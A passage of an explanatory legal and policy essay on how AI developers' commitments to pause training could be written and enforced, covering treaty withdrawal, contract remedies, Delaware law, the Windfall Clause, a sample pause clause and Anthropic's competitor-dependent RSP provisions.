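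Once a state has actually breached the treaty, article 60 gives the other states a remedy similar to Alder's. In a treaty with several parties, a state can ordinarily suspend its duties only towards the offender, and only if the breach specially affects it. But if a material breach by one party radically changes every party's position, each of the others can suspend its own performance altogether. Disarmament treaties are the standard example, and a treaty pausing AI training would probably qualify too. If Cedar's government let Cedar break the pause, the American government could stop restraining Alder even if Birch's government had complied.

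Negotiators have usually written withdrawal clauses into arms-control treaties rather than rely on these general rules. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state can withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state makes that decision itself, but must explain the events to the other parties and the UN Security Council. The United States used a similar clause, with six months' notice, to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia in 2002. It cited the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states, none of which had signed the treaty.

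Both of Alder's problems arose under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied. Meanwhile China, which had never signed the treaty, had built many missiles in that range, and President Trump complained about those too. In February 2019 the United States suspended its duties under the treaty because of Russia's alleged breach and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. It did not need to persuade a court that China's missiles had fundamentally changed the circumstances, because the treaty allowed it to leave.

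## How could a commitment be written so that competition does not end it?

A developer can accept the risk of competition in writing. The defenses of impracticability and frustration of purpose do not apply if the contract indicates otherwise, so a developer that agrees to pause even if its rivals release better models has given up most of its excuse in advance. Such a clause is fairly easy to write, but it is harder to find someone who will insist on the promise and to ensure that the developer loses more by breaking it than by keeping it.

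### Accepting the risk of a faster rival

Finance leases offer a well-tested model. A bank buys an aircraft that an airline has chosen, and the airline agrees to pay rent "come hell or high water", whatever happens to the aircraft or the airline's business. The bank wants that certainty because it is only supplying the money. In 2021 an English judge ruled that the Indian airline SpiceJet had to pay rent it owed under such leases, despite the pandemic and the worldwide grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX. Article 2A of the Uniform Commercial Code gives most American finance leases between businesses a similar effect once the customer accepts the equipment, even if the lease has no such clause.

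A developer's commitment should say that it still applies if competitors move faster or drop their safeguards. If the developer promised only to pause "regardless of market conditions", a judge might take that to cover falling prices but not a rival that had abandoned every safeguard. Even a well-written clause can't oblige a developer to break a law that requires it to proceed.

### A counterparty that will still want the pause

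A contract needs a named counterparty and consideration, which is something given in exchange for the promise. Judges rarely ask whether a price is fair, but under the Restatement a pretence of a bargain isn't enough, so a court might not enforce a contract that pays a developer one dollar for a pause.

The counterparty can also release the developer from its promise. A government that buys a pause this year might cancel it after an election because the new leaders care more about racing China. To guard against this, the developer could promise the pause to both a public agency and a safety charity, and require both to agree to any release. The contract could also give named outsiders a right to enforce it, which Wal-Mart's factory workers lacked.

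A published policy is much easier to change. Under version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic can publish a board-approved change and apply it the same day. A 90-day notice period would stop the company from dropping a safeguard in the week a rival launched a better model, but the company could still drop it after waiting 90 days.

Giving an outsider a veto would be stronger, but it may conflict with the law of Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated. Section 141(a) of the state's corporation statute puts the board in charge of the company. In a case about a founder's right to approve certain decisions in advance, the Delaware courts found that the right violated section 141(a) in an agreement about how to govern the company, but said such a right may be valid in a commercial agreement. The legislature then added section 122(18). According to the law firm Willkie's *2024 Delaware Year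 End Review* (2025), it lets a corporation make contracts with current or prospective shareholders for a minimum consideration that the board sets. A developer would probably be safest selling a specific promise about specific models in an ordinary commercial contract.

The board's lawyers might also ask for a "fiduciary out". Directors often negotiate one in a merger so they can abandon the deal if their duties to shareholders require it. In a pause contract, it would amount to a very broad competitor clause, because the directors could argue that a rival's progress had made waiting bad for shareholders.

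### Who decides when the pause ends?

Building contracts often make the owner's payment depend on an architect's certificate that the work is finished. Judges usually accept the certificate unless the architect acted dishonestly or in bad faith. An AI developer could promise to wait until a named laboratory certifies its safeguards, which would prevent it from ending the pause just because it was optimistic about them.

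The laboratory must be independent. Anthropic's RSP has sensible rules for choosing the external reviewers of its risk reports. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and their income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. But these reviewers only comment, while the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about the model.

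Even an independent evaluator may struggle to tell whether a developer has crossed an unclear threshold. One way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is for AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier pace, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes METR's review of Anthropic's unredacted August risk report. METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. It thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. If a pause had depended on the answer, either side could have made a reasonable case. A contract should therefore specify what happens when the evaluator is unsure, and the cautious rule is that the developer keeps waiting.

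Recent proposals would give the decision to pause to a public body. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) reports Amodei's suggestion that legislation could let a federal centre for AI standards determine when a pause is warranted. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) agrees that the government should be able to block dangerous training and releases. He thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable given current risk assessment, and has more faith in limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research. An inspector can measure computing power without judging how dangerous a model is, though a company could still dispute which work counts as research.

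### Making a breach expensive

The parties can agree in advance on a sum, called liquidated damages, that the developer must pay if it breaks its promise. Under section 356 of the Restatement, the sum must be reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving that loss. An unreasonably large sum is a penalty, and a court won't enforce it.

This rule is awkward for safety promises because the counterparty may lose little money when the developer breaks one. Willkie describes a similar problem in a Delaware merger case. The disputed term counted the premium shareholders would have earned as part of the target company's own damages. The court treated it as an unenforceable penalty, and the legislature later changed the statute for mergers. A public agency that demanded compensation for a danger to everyone else could meet the same objection. English law is more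 flexible. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park because the operator had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces available, even though it had lost no money.

In the earlier example of a $200 million pause, the developer would be $300 million better off if it broke its promise and returned the fee. Liquidated damages would have to exceed $300 million to remove the temptation. The public body would have to justify that figure by its own expected loss, not by the developer's gain.

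If the fee is in escrow, where a neutral third party holds it until the developer meets a condition, the public body doesn't have to sue to get it back. But the developer would still be choosing between $200 million for waiting and $500 million in profit for going ahead. Paying the developer $150 million for each month of the pause, all at the end, would make waiting slightly more profitable, since the four-month wait costs it about $125 million a month. The contract would then need a maximum length, or the developer might be slow to finish its safeguards. A judge is also less likely to see a penalty when the developer fails to earn a fee than when it forfeits its own deposit.

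Waiting may harm a developer less than it claims. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose when it announced on 30 November that it was delaying its next model. That is only one day's trading, and investors may have been pleased to learn that a stronger model existed.

### Orders to keep the promise

The public body could ask for an injunction instead of money. Judges normally refuse one if damages would be adequate. That rule favours the public body, because a higher risk of catastrophe is hard to price. Judges may also refuse if the promise is vague or the order would be hard to supervise. In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores* (1997), the House of Lords declined to make a company keep a loss-making supermarket open, although its lease required this. Judges might have had to rule repeatedly on whether the company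 was running the shop properly, and the order could have cost the company much more than the closure cost the landlord.

An order to test a model thoroughly would raise similar difficulties, but an order not to start a training run is simpler, particularly if inspectors can check the data centres.

Competition could still matter at this stage. Under section 364 of the Restatement, a court can refuse an order that would cause unreasonable hardship to the party that broke the contract or to others. A developer that had failed to prove impracticability could argue that an injunction would ruin it while reckless rivals carried on. The parties can't remove the judge's discretion, but they can state in the contract that they considered this hardship and agreed that damages would be inadequate.

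### The Windfall Clause

Researchers at Oxford tried to design a binding promise for AI developers well before Anthropic published its first policy. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that companies commit early to donating part of any extremely large profits from AI. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) followed with a longer report under the same title.

The 2019 proposal works like an income tax, with rates that depend on a company's profits as a share of the world's total output. The company gives nothing from profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, then 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of output, 20 per cent of those between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above that. In the paper's example, a company earns $5 trillion in a year when world output is $268 trillion:

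donation = 1% × ($2.68 trillion − $0.268 trillion) + 20% × ($5 trillion − $2.68 trillion) ≈ $488 billion

A promise to donate is ordinarily a gift, so it lacks consideration, meaning something given in return. Several developers could supply consideration by exchanging promises. Section 90 of the Restatement makes a pledge to charity binding without proof that anyone relied on it, although not every state follows that rule. The rule wouldn't directly cover a promise to pause, which isn't a donation. A developer could perhaps pledge to pay a charity if it trained a model above a certain scale, but a judge might treat the pledge as a disguised penalty.

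O'Keefe and colleagues also considered whether directors may give away so much of their shareholders' money. American courts generally defer to directors' business judgement, including on donations, and assess a decision by what the directors knew when they made it. For a company with a 1 per cent chance of ever earning such profits, they estimated the promise's expected cost at about $649 million in present value, roughly 60 per cent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They compared the promise to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was small. He eventually gained more than $5.3 billion from the options, but the board had to judge only their value in 2005.

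This defence is weaker for a pause, because a company that already has dangerous models could well lose money soon by waiting. Directors could more easily defend a pause contract if they signed it early or if the fee covered most of the expected loss.

The proposal is also designed to keep signatories competitive with companies that don't sign. A signatory pays only after it has made a fortune, whereas a pause slows a company while its rivals are still moving. The pledge might even reduce the incentive to race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models companies that all pledge part of the prize and so compete for a smaller one. But companies might evade the promise through loopholes or clever accounting, a concern raised in the original proposal. A developer could try similar tricks with a pause, for example by splitting one large training run into several smaller ones.

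### A sample clause

Suppose that a public agency and a safety foundation sign a contract with a developer. Its main terms might read:

1. The Agency will pay the Developer $150 million for each month of the pause, when the pause ends. In return, the Developer will not train any model above the agreed scale until the Laboratory certifies its safeguards, or for twelve months, whichever is shorter.
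2. The parties expect other companies to train and release more capable models, perhaps without comparable safeguards and faster than anyone can predict. The Developer accepts this risk, including any loss of customers, staff, investment or market position.
3. The purpose of the pause is to limit the danger from the Developer's own models, whatever other companies do.
4. If the Laboratory cannot act, the Agency will appoint another, and the Developer will continue to wait.
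5. The pause ends early only if the law compels the Developer to train the model, or if the Agency and the Foundation both agree in writing and publish their reasons 30 days beforehand.

| Words in the contract | Effect on the developer's excuse |
|---|---|
| "or for twelve months" | Caps the hardship and gives the promise a definite end |
| "expect other companies to train and release more capable models" | Defeats a claim that the rivals' restraint was a basic assumption |
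| "faster than anyone can predict" | Answers Alcoa's argument that the change was far larger than both sides expected |
| "accepts this risk, including any loss" | Puts commercial hardship on the developer, which defeats most impracticability claims |
| "whatever other companies do" | Defeats a frustration claim, because a rival's progress leaves the purpose intact |
| "the Developer will continue to wait" | Stops the loss of an evaluator from releasing the developer |
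| "only if the law compels" | Keeps the excuse for legal compulsion |
| "both agree in writing" | Gives the developer a way out of a harmful pause without going to court |

Under the clause, the developer could still argue that waiting endangered the public in an emergency like the attacks on hospitals imagined earlier. The parties could address this by letting the agency permit one training run to stop such attacks.

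### A promise that depends on rivals

In Appendix A of the current RSP, Anthropic takes the opposite approach and makes its duties depend on what its competitors do. It describes three situations:

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has a "highly capable" model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and must delay development and release as needed until it does.
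- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall protection, as far as it can tell, and delay its own highly capable models until it does.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** Anthropic has strong evidence that a rival's safeguard is a significant improvement on its own and that it could do the same at similar or lower cost. It must make a significant effort to catch up, but need not delay anything.

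An unconditional pause would apply in several situations where Appendix A does not:

| Situation when safeguards are inadequate | Unconditional pause | Appendix A |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Must wait | Must wait while it believes its lead is significant |
| All close rivals are well protected | Must wait | Must wait until it matches them |
| One close rival is careless | Must wait | No duty to wait |
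| Anthropic can't tell how careful its rivals are | Must wait | Probably no duty to wait |

A single careless company near the front is therefore enough to remove the duty, which is when people most wanted a pause commitment to hold. The standards of evidence also favour going ahead. Anthropic must wait only if it has clear evidence of its lead, but it can resume once it stops believing in that lead. It concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

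Anthropic faces an extra check if it goes ahead largely because its models add little to a danger that other companies already pose. Both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the risk report. The report must compare competitors' safeguards and describe what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation.

Appendix A may soon matter. According to Zinner, Anthropic told investors in a filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy uses the same threshold to define a highly capable model. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Anthropic may therefore be close to having a highly capable model, but it would also need clear evidence that OpenAI and Google were not.

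### Rigid and flexible promises

The best argument for a rigid promise is that people can plan around it. A promise that lapses when a rival catches up is little use to someone who fears a race. If Google knew that Anthropic would wait, it would have one less reason to hurry. A firm promise may also attract staff. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices persuaded them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices, but recruits can hardly cite a promise that may lapse before they start work.

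Defenders of flexible promises reply that a developer won't readily admit to crossing a threshold if the admission would force it to stop. Anthropic's November filing gives them some support. Meeting the threshold now requires the company to keep detailed logs of its AI development and pursue ambitious security research, but it doesn't automatically require a pause. Anthropic might well have been slower to declare the threshold met if that had meant pausing, though a company selling shares also has a legal reason to be frank with investors, so the lack of an automatic pause may not fully explain the disclosure.

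Rigid commitments may also deter developers from promising anything substantial, since a company is more willing to bind itself to something that requires little of it. In November, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to help build later ones, and Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to 14 days as AI progress accelerated, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. He describes the company's six-week delay as postponing one training run while other research continued, and estimates it would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These estimates are very uncertain, but a developer could fully keep both promises without making much difference.

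Some rigid promises are worth having anyway, because a company can keep them even when a rival is faster. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit unconditionally to minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, and to getting board approval before it releases models above a certain capability level.

For a long pause, a contract could combine the two approaches. The developer might agree to wait three months whatever happens, and then up to nine more, ending early if an outside inspector finds that a named rival has trained a model above the same scale without comparable safeguards. The developer would not have to wait the full year while that rival went ahead, but unlike Anthropic under Appendix A, it would need the inspector's finding before it could resume early.
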